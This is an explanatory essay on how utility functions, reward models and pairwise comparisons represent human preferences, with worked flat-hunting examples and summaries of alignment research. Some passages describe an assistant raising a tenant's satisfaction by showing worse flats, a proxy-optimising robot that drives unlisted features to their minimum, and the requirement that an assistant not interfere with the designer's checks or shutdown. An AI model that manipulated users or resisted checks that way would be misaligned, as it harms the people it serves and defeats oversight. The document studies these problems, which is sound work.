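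A record of which options a person prefers can leave out how strongly they prefer them, even when no gamble is involved. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer choosing between two versions of a language model. One version corrects a factual error in its answer to one prompt, and the other improves the style of its answer to another prompt. Each version wins one comparison, so counting wins gives a tie, although most people would probably care more about the error. They prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can reliably find the version people prefer overall.

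To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for the better one. Models trained with these judgements did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than models trained on comparisons alone. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has, so it works better for comparing one person's preferences than for comparing preferences between people.

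### Adding up two people's scores

Ana and Ben decide to share a flat, and they disagree about the three on offer. Each scores their own worst option 0 and their own best option 1:

| Flat | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's scores doubled | Sum with Ana's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Doubling someone's scores doesn't change the preferences those scores represent, but here it changes which flat has the highest total. Each of the three flats comes first in one of the sums.

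Suppose that Ana, Ben and the assistant all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and share the same beliefs, and that the assistant prefers one option to another whenever both Ana and Ben do. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the assistant must then maximise a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities. The theorem doesn't give the weights. Harsanyi proposed equal weights because he thought an impartial person should imagine being equally likely to turn out to be anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only once someone has chosen a common unit for utility, and scoring everyone from 0 to 1 is just one convention.

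If one person finds a mask inconvenient and another will fall severely ill without it, the illness plainly matters more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't rule out such comparisons, but they argue that these judgements need a moral justification, which utility theory doesn't supply.

The assistant also needs to know what question each person was answering. In another of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The total may be a fair measure of enjoyment, but it doesn't show whether those users think the developer should offer such a model.

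### Preferences that change

A stored function describes the tenant's preferences on the day they answered the questions. If they later discover that their balcony faces a busy road, they may stop wanting a balcony. This kind of change is fairly easy to handle because it comes from new information. The assistant can aim for what the tenant would prefer if they were better informed, and can treat noise as a separate feature.

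Changes in the tenant's preferences are harder to handle when they don't come from learning something, for instance when the tenant takes up gardening or gets used to a small flat. Neither the old preferences nor the new ones are mistaken. The designer can store a separate function for each year, but then somebody has to decide how much weight each year gets, which is much like the problem of weighting Ana against Ben.

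Answering the questions can shape what the tenant wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences while they interact with a system, so a record from one moment can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Suppose the only flat available would satisfy the tenant at 3 out of 10, but they rate it at 7 after the assistant has shown them worse flats for a month. If the designer measures success by satisfaction at signing, the assistant has raised its score from 3 to 7 without finding a better flat. If the designer keeps the original function, the flat still scores 3, but the assistant will also ignore changes that the tenant is glad to have made.

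### What happens when the designer leaves out a feature

In the cases so far, the function fits the tenant's existing choices, but a designer may also write one that covers only some of what the tenant cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when maximising such a function leaves the person worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

In this model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. A robot receives a stand-in function that covers only J of these features, where J is less than L. It then changes the world step by step, and the function's value either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

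Suppose an AI assistant is choosing a flat for a tenant who has £2,000 a month to divide between rent and everything else, and a flat's quality depends only on its rent. If r is the rent and m is the money left over, both in hundreds of pounds, the tenant's true utility is √r + √m. If the assistant borrows in the tenant's name, a loss of one point for each £100 of monthly debt replaces √m. The designer remembered only the flat, so the stand-in function is √r.

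| Rent | Money left | Stand-in utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | £1,600 | 2 | 6 |
| £1,000 | £1,000 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| £1,600 | £400 | 4 | 6 |
| £2,000 | £0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| £2,500 | −£500 | 5 | 0 |
| £3,600 | −£1,600 | 6 | −10 |

The assistant prefers each row to the one above it. If the tenant starts in a £400 room, the assistant's first changes help the tenant. Beyond £1,000, further changes start to do harm, and beyond £1,600 the tenant would have been better off without the assistant. A designer who tested the assistant only on cheap rooms would see its utility and the tenant's rise together.

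Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the stand-in ends up at its lowest possible value. In the example, that value is the tenant's borrowing limit, so how bad the result is depends on the limit. If the bank requires the tenant to keep £400, the assistant stops at a true utility of 6, which is where the tenant started.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. Pick any level of true utility, however low. The robot will eventually push the person below it, whichever features the stand-in covers and however the robot searches, if two conditions hold:

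- **Extremes are impossible or bad:** among the states that are feasible and at least as good as the chosen level, no feature can grow or shrink without limit. (Formally, this set of states is compact.)
- **The floor is low enough:** at least one missing feature can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee this broad. It typically holds when each extra unit of resources put into a feature adds less utility than the last. It fails if a pound of rent is always worth as much to the tenant as a pound in hand, because moving money from one to the other then never makes the tenant worse off.

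Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the utility function because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes that function, the designer's true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of the four features.

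### Changing the function along the way

One remedy is to require the robot to leave the missing features as they are. Any increase in the stand-in's utility then makes the person better off, provided the stand-in assigns the right values to the listed features given the current state of the missing ones. In the two-feature example, though, an assistant that can't spend any of the tenant's £1,600 can't improve the flat either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features.

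The designer can also check the results at regular intervals and then replace the function or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot may waste resources, since it could wreck a feature missing from the function for a tiny gain before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from missing features only what it puts into listed ones. At each check, the designer lists the features where a small increase in resources would add the most true utility.

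At a rent of £400, extra money adds utility at a rate of 0.25 per £100 if it is spent on rent and 0.125 if the tenant keeps it, so the designer should list the flat. At £1,000 the rates are equal, and the designer should switch the assistant off. The designer has to check often enough that the assistant can't get from £400 to £2,500 between checks, and the assistant must not interfere with the checks.

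Combining the two remedies works best in theory. At each check, the designer lists only the features with the highest and lowest rates, and the robot holds everything else fixed. The person's utility then converges to the best achievable level, provided that the resource limits and that utility both have a suitably regular shape.

Each of these stand-in functions can be very short, but the designer has to know how much every feature matters at every check. The assistant needs less storage because the designer keeps this information and provides it a little at a time.

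### When every feature is there but the weights are wrong

The philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only utility functions that omit features, while a designer might include every feature in simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues examine this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) and find that including every feature guarantees less than one might hope.

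Suppose the assistant's function includes the tenant's spare money but gives the flat three times its proper weight, so the assistant maximises 3√r + √m. It will choose a rent of £1,800 and leave £200. The tenant's true utility is then 5.66, still below the 6 they started with, even though the function includes everything the tenant values.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds with bounded features. For practically any state where no feature can improve without another getting worse, some function increases with every feature and has its maximum at that state. In their example, a restaurant's AI system may sacrifice customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals, even though its utility function increases with both.

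A single wrong value in a utility function can make an agent choose a disastrous outcome. In one example, an AI system sets two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. Its utility function has the correct values for three of them but assigns 1 instead of 0 to the fourth, in which two trains crash. An agent that picked a setting at random would cause the crash a quarter of the time, but one that maximises this function would cause it every time.

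Cross and colleagues show only that such functions exist and fit the designer's tests. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and they expect that with strict tests the most natural functions would be well aligned. They suggest limiting how hard the system optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks an action at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

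### How long would a safe function have to be?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect safety directly to storage. They ask how many bits of information about a designer's preferences a fixed function must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is

bits ≥ (1/p) × d.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable single outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The factor d grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The first factor is necessary because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the function has to identify a long list of alternatives.

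Suppose that 0.5 counts as safe, while an agent that maximises an arbitrary function can expect about 0.01. Then d is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the function needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which any phone can store. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

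The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Without such a pattern, no utility function has a short description anyway. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the bound may stay just as large. But that version still assumes that different groups of outcomes are unrelated. The tenant's preferences don't fit that assumption, because a balcony adds value to thousands of kinds of flat. The result is therefore a serious warning where nobody can find such a pattern, but a weak one for settings like flat-hunting.

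Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can provide, some function of that size is better than no information, as long as the agent optimises it only gently. For the tenant's assistant, the one-term function √r is useful up to a rent of £1,000. But limiting an agent can also reduce the good it does. They suggest that learning people's preferences during use might reduce the risk without this loss.

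### The case for richer models of value

Some researchers conclude that designers should stop treating preferences as the target. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most rely on preferences instead of defining values. Their sample probably exaggerates this, because they drew it from papers citing four influential works, at least three of which are about training AI systems on human comparisons.

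Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a human decision as having three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, weighs these standards against each other as far as they can, and then chooses. A utility function stores only the result of the weighing. If the person later weighs the standards differently, perhaps because they are choosing as a parent rather than as an employee, the stored result is out of date.

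They still accept utility functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost and a single number works well enough. For general-purpose assistants, they recommend aiming at the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would still learn what each user prefers, but it would also respect other people and leave its user room to change. If an angry user asked for something harmful, it might try to talk them out of it.

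Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support each other. In one method, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A list of preferences would record whether each person wants ChatGPT to recommend one option over the other. The interviewer instead asks what they would pay attention to when wording the reply, and they may name kindness or support. Edelman and colleagues hope that such answers will carry over to new situations better than rankings or slogans. If honesty and tact conflict, a system could look for a broader value, such as respect, that explains when each should come first.

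The proposal addresses the problem Ana and Ben raised, since it records reasons along with choices. But Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and someone also has to decide what counts as a value. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, agrees that matching preferences is the wrong aim, but holds that the deeper problem is that many sincere preferences do harm. A fuller record of someone's reasons wouldn't make those preferences less harmful.

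### Keeping the function uncertain

A defender of utility functions can reply that most of these omissions are faults in particular functions. The designer can add commuting time to the description of each outcome if reasons matter, and the tenant's past if that matters. If the designer doesn't know the right function, the assistant can store several, give each a probability, and keep asking questions.

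Suppose the assistant has a new client with the same ranking as Ana and Ben. It thinks the client is equally likely to have either of their reasons, so the flat by the new station is worth either 6 or 0. Another flat is certainly worth 4. Without asking, the assistant should take the second flat, because the one by the station is worth only 3 on average. If it first asks why the client wants to live near work, it gets 6 half the time and 4 otherwise, an average of 5. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the trouble to the client amounts to less than one point. An assistant that had stored only the average of 3 would have no reason to ask.

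Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this kind of uncertainty may make even a utility-maximising agent safe, and they describe a good assistant as one that never presumes to be certain about a person's values. Both sides therefore want the assistant to ask questions and to represent more than one fixed ranking. They disagree about whether the thing it is uncertain about is a utility function.

The effect on storage depends on how the doubts are related. If the assistant has ten separate yes-or-no doubts and stores a complete function for every combination of answers, it needs 1,024 functions. If the function is additive, it can instead store a best estimate and a margin of error for each of ten weights, which takes twenty numbers. Recording how the errors in each pair of weights are related takes 45 more, which is still far less than a table of 1,024 utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject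 a plain list of comparisons as extremely inefficient and say that any practical replacement for utility functions should also be compact.

Uncertainty about the listed weights doesn't cover features that nobody listed. If every function the assistant considers ignores the tenant's spare money, the assistant is in effect certain that the money is worthless, however unsure it is about balconies, and it will spend the money without asking. The designer can guard against this by having the assistant treat large changes to anything unlisted as probably bad, which is a cautious form of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy. This takes little storage, but the assistant will sometimes avoid changes the tenant would have liked.

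## What is lost when human comparisons are compressed into a learned score?

Nobody has a good list of the features that make one chatbot answer better than another, so developers have people compare answers, then train a network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The model gives each answer a score and so serves as a stand-in utility function for the people who made the comparisons.

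### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a company is training a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. For each question, the chatbot writes two answers and an annotator picks the better one. The company usually assumes that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1, and the formula predicts that annotators will pick A 75% of the time. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 90% when the difference is 2.2.

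A program fits the network to the comparisons by adjusting it to make each annotator's choice more probable. If the network gave A a 75% chance and the annotator picked A, the program slightly widens the gap between the two scores, whereas if the annotator picked B, it narrows the gap with an adjustment three times as strong. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

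Adding 5 to every score doesn't change any prediction, but doubling every score turns a 75% chance that an annotator prefers one answer into a 90% chance. The differences between scores therefore measure how reliably annotators pick one answer over another, which may not match how much better it is. If every annotator notices a typo and picks the other answer, the score gap will be large even if nobody minds the typo much.

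### 64 scores or 2,016 judgements

The alternative to a reward model is a network that reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, compare how much computation the two approaches need. To rank 64 candidate answers, a reward model reads each answer once, so it runs 64 times. A pairwise network has to run 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 times to cover every pair, reading two answers each time. Its prediction can also depend on which answer comes first, so a careful developer runs each pair in both orders, which takes 4,032 runs.

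Much of this gap again arises because the pairwise network's verdicts may not be transitive, so the developer needs all 2,016 comparisons. If the verdicts were sure to be transitive, merge sort could rank the 64 answers with at most 321 comparisons, and finding the best answer would take only 63.

A reward model takes text as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on about 80,000 comparisons, and it can score any answer to any question, though the score may be wrong for answers unlike those in the training data.

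Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly and treats the change in the chatbot's own probabilities as the score:

r(A) = β × ln(new probability of A ÷ old probability of A)

The developer chooses the constant β. If β is 0.5, and training has made A three times as likely and B a third as likely, the scores differ by 0.5 × ln 9, or about 1.1. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a 75% chance of beating B. With DPO, the developer doesn't have to train and run a second network. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so each answer has a single implied score. DPO therefore also loses whatever a single score can't represent.

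### When grades and verdicts disagree

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as the judge. The judge can grade answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. If its judgements came from one stable score, both methods would rank the answers in the same order.

A language model's scores often conflict with its own pairwise comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that when Llama-3.1-70B graded answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, the two methods conflicted for 23.32% of pairs. Some of these conflicts come from rounding. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. If only the most likely grade is recorded, both get a 4, even though their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. When Wang and colleagues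 used a finer scale and recorded such averages, the conflicts fell to 14.89%.

The remaining conflicts suggest that comparing two answers side by side reveals differences that grading each one separately misses. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier findings that pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than grades and closer to human judgement. A reward model learns from comparisons but scores one answer at a time.

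### How often do judgements go in circles?

A single score can't represent a cycle, but a cycle in a few verdicts doesn't show that the score is wrong, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts some inconsistent choices. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, and B scores 1.1 higher than C, then A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, and A beats C 90% of the time. If an annotator judges each pair once, the three verdicts form a cycle 11% of the time. If all three scores are equal, this happens 25% of the time.

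Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models compare school texts by how easy they are to read, and student essays by quality. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The rate of strict cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, was 0.0% for every model on both sets of texts. But between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples broke transitivity through ties, where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. A single score can explain this pattern if the judge can't detect small differences, just as a tenant might ignore a £25 difference in rent.

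Wang and colleagues also traced most violations to ties. When Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, 15.22% of small sets of answers contained a violation. Using the judge's probabilities to decide close comparisons reduced this to 4.40%.

Older models did worse in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive in about 4% to 8% of cases, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 21% to 23%, not far below the rate for coin tosses. But when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the test questions, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots it had judged.

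Inconsistent judgments between close options may do little harm to the final ranking. In Brocai and Becker's test on school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict for 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' ranking almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the judges, consistency on pairs that people rated far apart predicted ranking accuracy well, but consistency on close pairs did not. Close pairs matter more when all the options are similar, as when a developer compares the best chatbots with each other.

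Cycles also matter when each place in the ranking affects a person. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had language models decide which homeless households and emergency patients to prioritise. They measured cycles with the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. A program can calculate it from how many comparisons each person wins. Suppose five patients win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons. The first beats everyone, the last loses to everyone, and the other three form a cycle. Five patients can form at most five cycles, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The order of the middle three then depends on how the program happens to break the cycle.

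A model can have a high coefficient and still give a different ranking the next time. Of the three models that Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

### Cycles that come from a group

Like the three-person committee described earlier, a group of annotators can produce a cycle even if each has a consistent ranking. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model fitted to their choices gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair even though the true split is two to one.

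*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to a single language model. If the model follows different consistent orderings on different occasions, its combined choices can form a cycle. A ranking fitted to those combined choices can also look stable even though the model's ordering differs between conversations.

A group cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower limit on this probability by splitting the answers into separate groups of three. Three annotators with completely random rankings form a cycle over three answers one time in 18. Sixty-four answers contain 21 separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 70%. Real annotators agree about many answers, which makes cycles rarer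 than they would be with random rankings.

### One score for people who disagree

Disagreement can distort a reward model even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers a network trained on a mixed group's choices, with no record of who made each one. It proves that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

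Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to either alternative. This happens because the program adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, and in the Bradley–Terry model a higher average win rate always means a higher score. If the company left C out of the comparisons, A would score higher than B. So the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the annotators saw.

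Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would get the highest score.

Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it adds an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer lower and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

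If people's opinions vary in the same way around each answer's average, the learned scores rank answers by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't guarantee that ranking, a limit that Whitfill and Slocum also found.

Developers can also filter out examples on which annotators disagree before training starts. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. Filtering removes careless answers, but also questions on which people's values conflict, so the network learns a consensus that may not exist.

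### Answers that annotators can't compare

Chatbot companies usually require annotators to pick one of two answers. Suppose a tenant asks whether to report a neighbour who sublets illegally. One answer is blunt but useful, the other is kind but vague, and the annotators find them incomparable. As Benavoli and colleagues warned, the annotators' forced choices may change from day to day, and the program will treat those changes as error.

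If the choices split evenly, the two answers get equal scores, whether everyone was indifferent or half the annotators strongly preferred each answer. The company might want to respond differently in these two cases, but it can't use the scores to tell them apart.

The scores also give wrong predictions when one answer improves slightly. Suppose the company corrects a small mistake in the blunt answer, and annotators pick the corrected version over the original 95% of the time. They still can't compare either version with the kind answer, so those choices still split 50-50. No set of scores fits all three results. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that the corrected version will beat the original 79% of the time instead of 95%, and the kind answer 66% of the time instead of 50%.

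Two studies from November 2026 let annotators decline to pick a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, annotators judged 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could call a tie. Five of them agreed only moderately, but in 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one called a tie where another picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. In *DramaGrow*, five people compared scripts for drama series and could answer "hard to distinguish". All five gave the same answer on 81 of 135 pairs, but only three did on 21 others.

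A forced choice probably turns many ties into noise. A tie button is easy to add, but it doesn't separate indifference from incomparability. To distinguish them, the company would need another button or a follow-up comparison with a slightly improved answer.

### Vectors instead of scores

A pairwise network can represent cycles, but it is slow. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that it also needs a lot of data to learn transitivity where preferences are transitive. A reward model has transitivity built in.

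Allowing cycles can also make fitting harder. If a program stores one Bradley–Terry score per option, the measure of how well the scores fit the data is concave, like a single hill, so a program that keeps improving the fit will reach the best one. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no parametric model with a concave measure of fit can represent cycles. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to reach the best fit anyway, so this difficulty mainly affects simpler models.

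Zhang and colleagues' general preference model represents cyclic preferences while processing each answer only once. It gives each answer a vector, a short list of numbers, and calculates the preference between two answers from their vectors. If each vector has two numbers, we can picture each answer as a position on a clock face. An answer beats any other that is less than half a turn behind it. If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 8 and C at 4, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

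The strength of each preference is the sine of the angle between the two positions, here 0.87, times a factor that the network sets for each question. A factor of 0.8 gives each preference a two-thirds chance, the same as for the three annotators whose rankings form a cycle. Longer vectors work like several clocks whose results are added together. To compare 64 answers, the network runs once for each answer, and a program then does a short calculation for each of the 2,016 pairs, which takes almost no time.

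Zhang and colleagues' model predicted every choice correctly on cyclic preferences they had constructed, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. Their model also beat Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, by 7.4 percentage points with a small network and 1.3 with a larger one.

Newer results are less favourable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that vectors of a fixed length can't always represent a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. The clock makes this easy to see. A cycle has to go all the way round, while one answer can beat only what lies in the half turn behind it. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the vector, and a high enough score lets an answer beat the whole cycle. They tested all three designs on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick out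 the best of four answers:

| Design | Numbers per answer | Accuracy, Gemma-2B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1 | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Vector | 2 | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| Vector | 4 | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Score and vector | 3 | 57.63% | 70.95% |

With the larger network, vectors alone do no better than a single score, and combining the two gains less than one point. A test with correct answers is likely to contain few cycles, so it may understate what the vectors can do. But the results also suggest that a single score loses little accuracy when some answers really are better than others.

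### Choosing an answer when none is best

When people's preferences are cyclic, a chatbot still needs a rule for choosing an answer. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the choice as a game between two chatbots. Both answer the same question, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is a chatbot that no rival can beat more than half the time. That chatbot may need to vary its answers to achieve this.

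Suppose people prefer response A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, so a chatbot trained on a single score will learn to give A. A rival that always gives C would then win 60% of the time. The Nash solution is to give A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time, so that any rival wins half the time on average.

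In one common self-play method, the chatbot writes several answers to each question, and a preference model estimates how often each answer would beat the others. Training then makes the winning answers more likely, and the process repeats. With eight answers per question, a pairwise network has to run 28 times in each round, once for each pair, while a vector model runs eight times, once for each answer.

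Huang and colleagues trained a chatbot this way with preference models based on Gemma-2B. On the Arena-Hard test, the chatbot won 40.9% of comparisons when the preference model used a single score, 42.1% with vectors, and 46.8% with their combined model and a training schedule that starts by emphasising the score.

The Nash solution also changes the outcome for the annotators who split 60 to 40. It always gives A, with or without C, because most people prefer A to each alternative. But it doesn't help the students who need the Pell Grant. If 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves out the grant, the Nash solution never gives the one that includes it.

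### Keeping more than one number

To detect that kind of disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the network predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, it predicts two numbers, an average and a spread. A wide spread suggests that the score depends on something missing from the network's input, such as the annotator's income.

They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model that learned a single score rated the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. This fell to 13.4% for a model that learned a distribution of scores and ranked answers by a very pessimistic estimate from it. That model was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2%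 for the single-score model. The pessimistic estimate works here because a harmful answer that some annotators would like and others would hate has a wide spread of scores, which makes its estimate low. It would also lower the Pell Grant answer's score, so a developer has to look at why people disagree before deciding how to handle it.

Another option is to keep separate scores for different objectives, such as safety and usefulness. Bao and colleagues suggest comparing these scores and treating a conflict between them as a sign that the question needs special handling.

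*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the parts of a vector separate during training. A chatbot writes eight answers to each question, and a vector model with three clocks compares them on each clock separately. The program rescales the three sets of results to the same spread before adding them up. Without rescaling, length would dominate the total if the answers differed much more in length than in accuracy. If the differences start to concentrate on one clock, the program also reduces that clock's weight.

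They tested the resulting chatbots on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with a reference answer and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. All the chatbots started from the same model, Llama-3-8B:

| Training method | What it learns from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Comparisons, with no separate reward model | 40.30% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | A single score | 41.92% |
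| Self-play | A single score | 42.55% |
| Self-play | Vectors, averaged into one number per answer | 39.45% |
| Umer and colleagues' method | Vectors, with the parts kept separate | 56.51% |

The vectors alone don't explain the gain, because self-play did worse with vectors than with a single score. The standard method differs from Umer and colleagues' mainly in using one score, so the separate rescaling and the monitoring probably caused the gain. The win rates are based on the judgements of one older language model, and people might judge the answers differently.

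The vector model adds little computation because it processes each answer once, as a reward model does, and produces six numbers instead of one. Each answer still gets a single number that determines how training changes the chatbot. But that number measures only how the answer compares with the other seven, and the program can discard it after the update.

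## Do current language models have preferences that a utility function describes?

Developers train a language model to predict text and then, usually, to give answers that a reward model scores highly. They don't write a utility function into it, but the finished model will choose between two outcomes when asked, and an observer can fit a utility function to many such choices. As with the rule-based flat-hunting assistant, the model may not store that function.

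Several research groups have measured language models' preferences since 2025. The models they tested mostly came out between 2023 and mid-2026, so they are older than today's leading models.

### Fitting a function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour an option because of its position.

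They then gave each outcome two numbers, an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next:

chance that x beats y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. If the averages differ by 0.8 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 79% of the time. If both variances are 2, that probability falls to 66%.

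The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose averages seemed close and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far. They used the answers to fit a function with 1,000 numbers, two per outcome, and tested it on other pairs picked at random. It correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices. When they fitted the same kind of function to coin tosses, it predicted 50.3% correctly.

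The fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (the correlation was 0.76). In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three options, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each preference.

These choices compress well, though not completely. A pairwise table of them takes 124,750 bits, while a ranking of the 500 outcomes takes 4,500. If the ranking gets about 8% of pairs wrong, an exact record also needs a list of about 10,000 exceptions, which takes about 50,000 bits if they follow no pattern. But many of the exceptions are probably near-ties, where a wrong prediction matters little.

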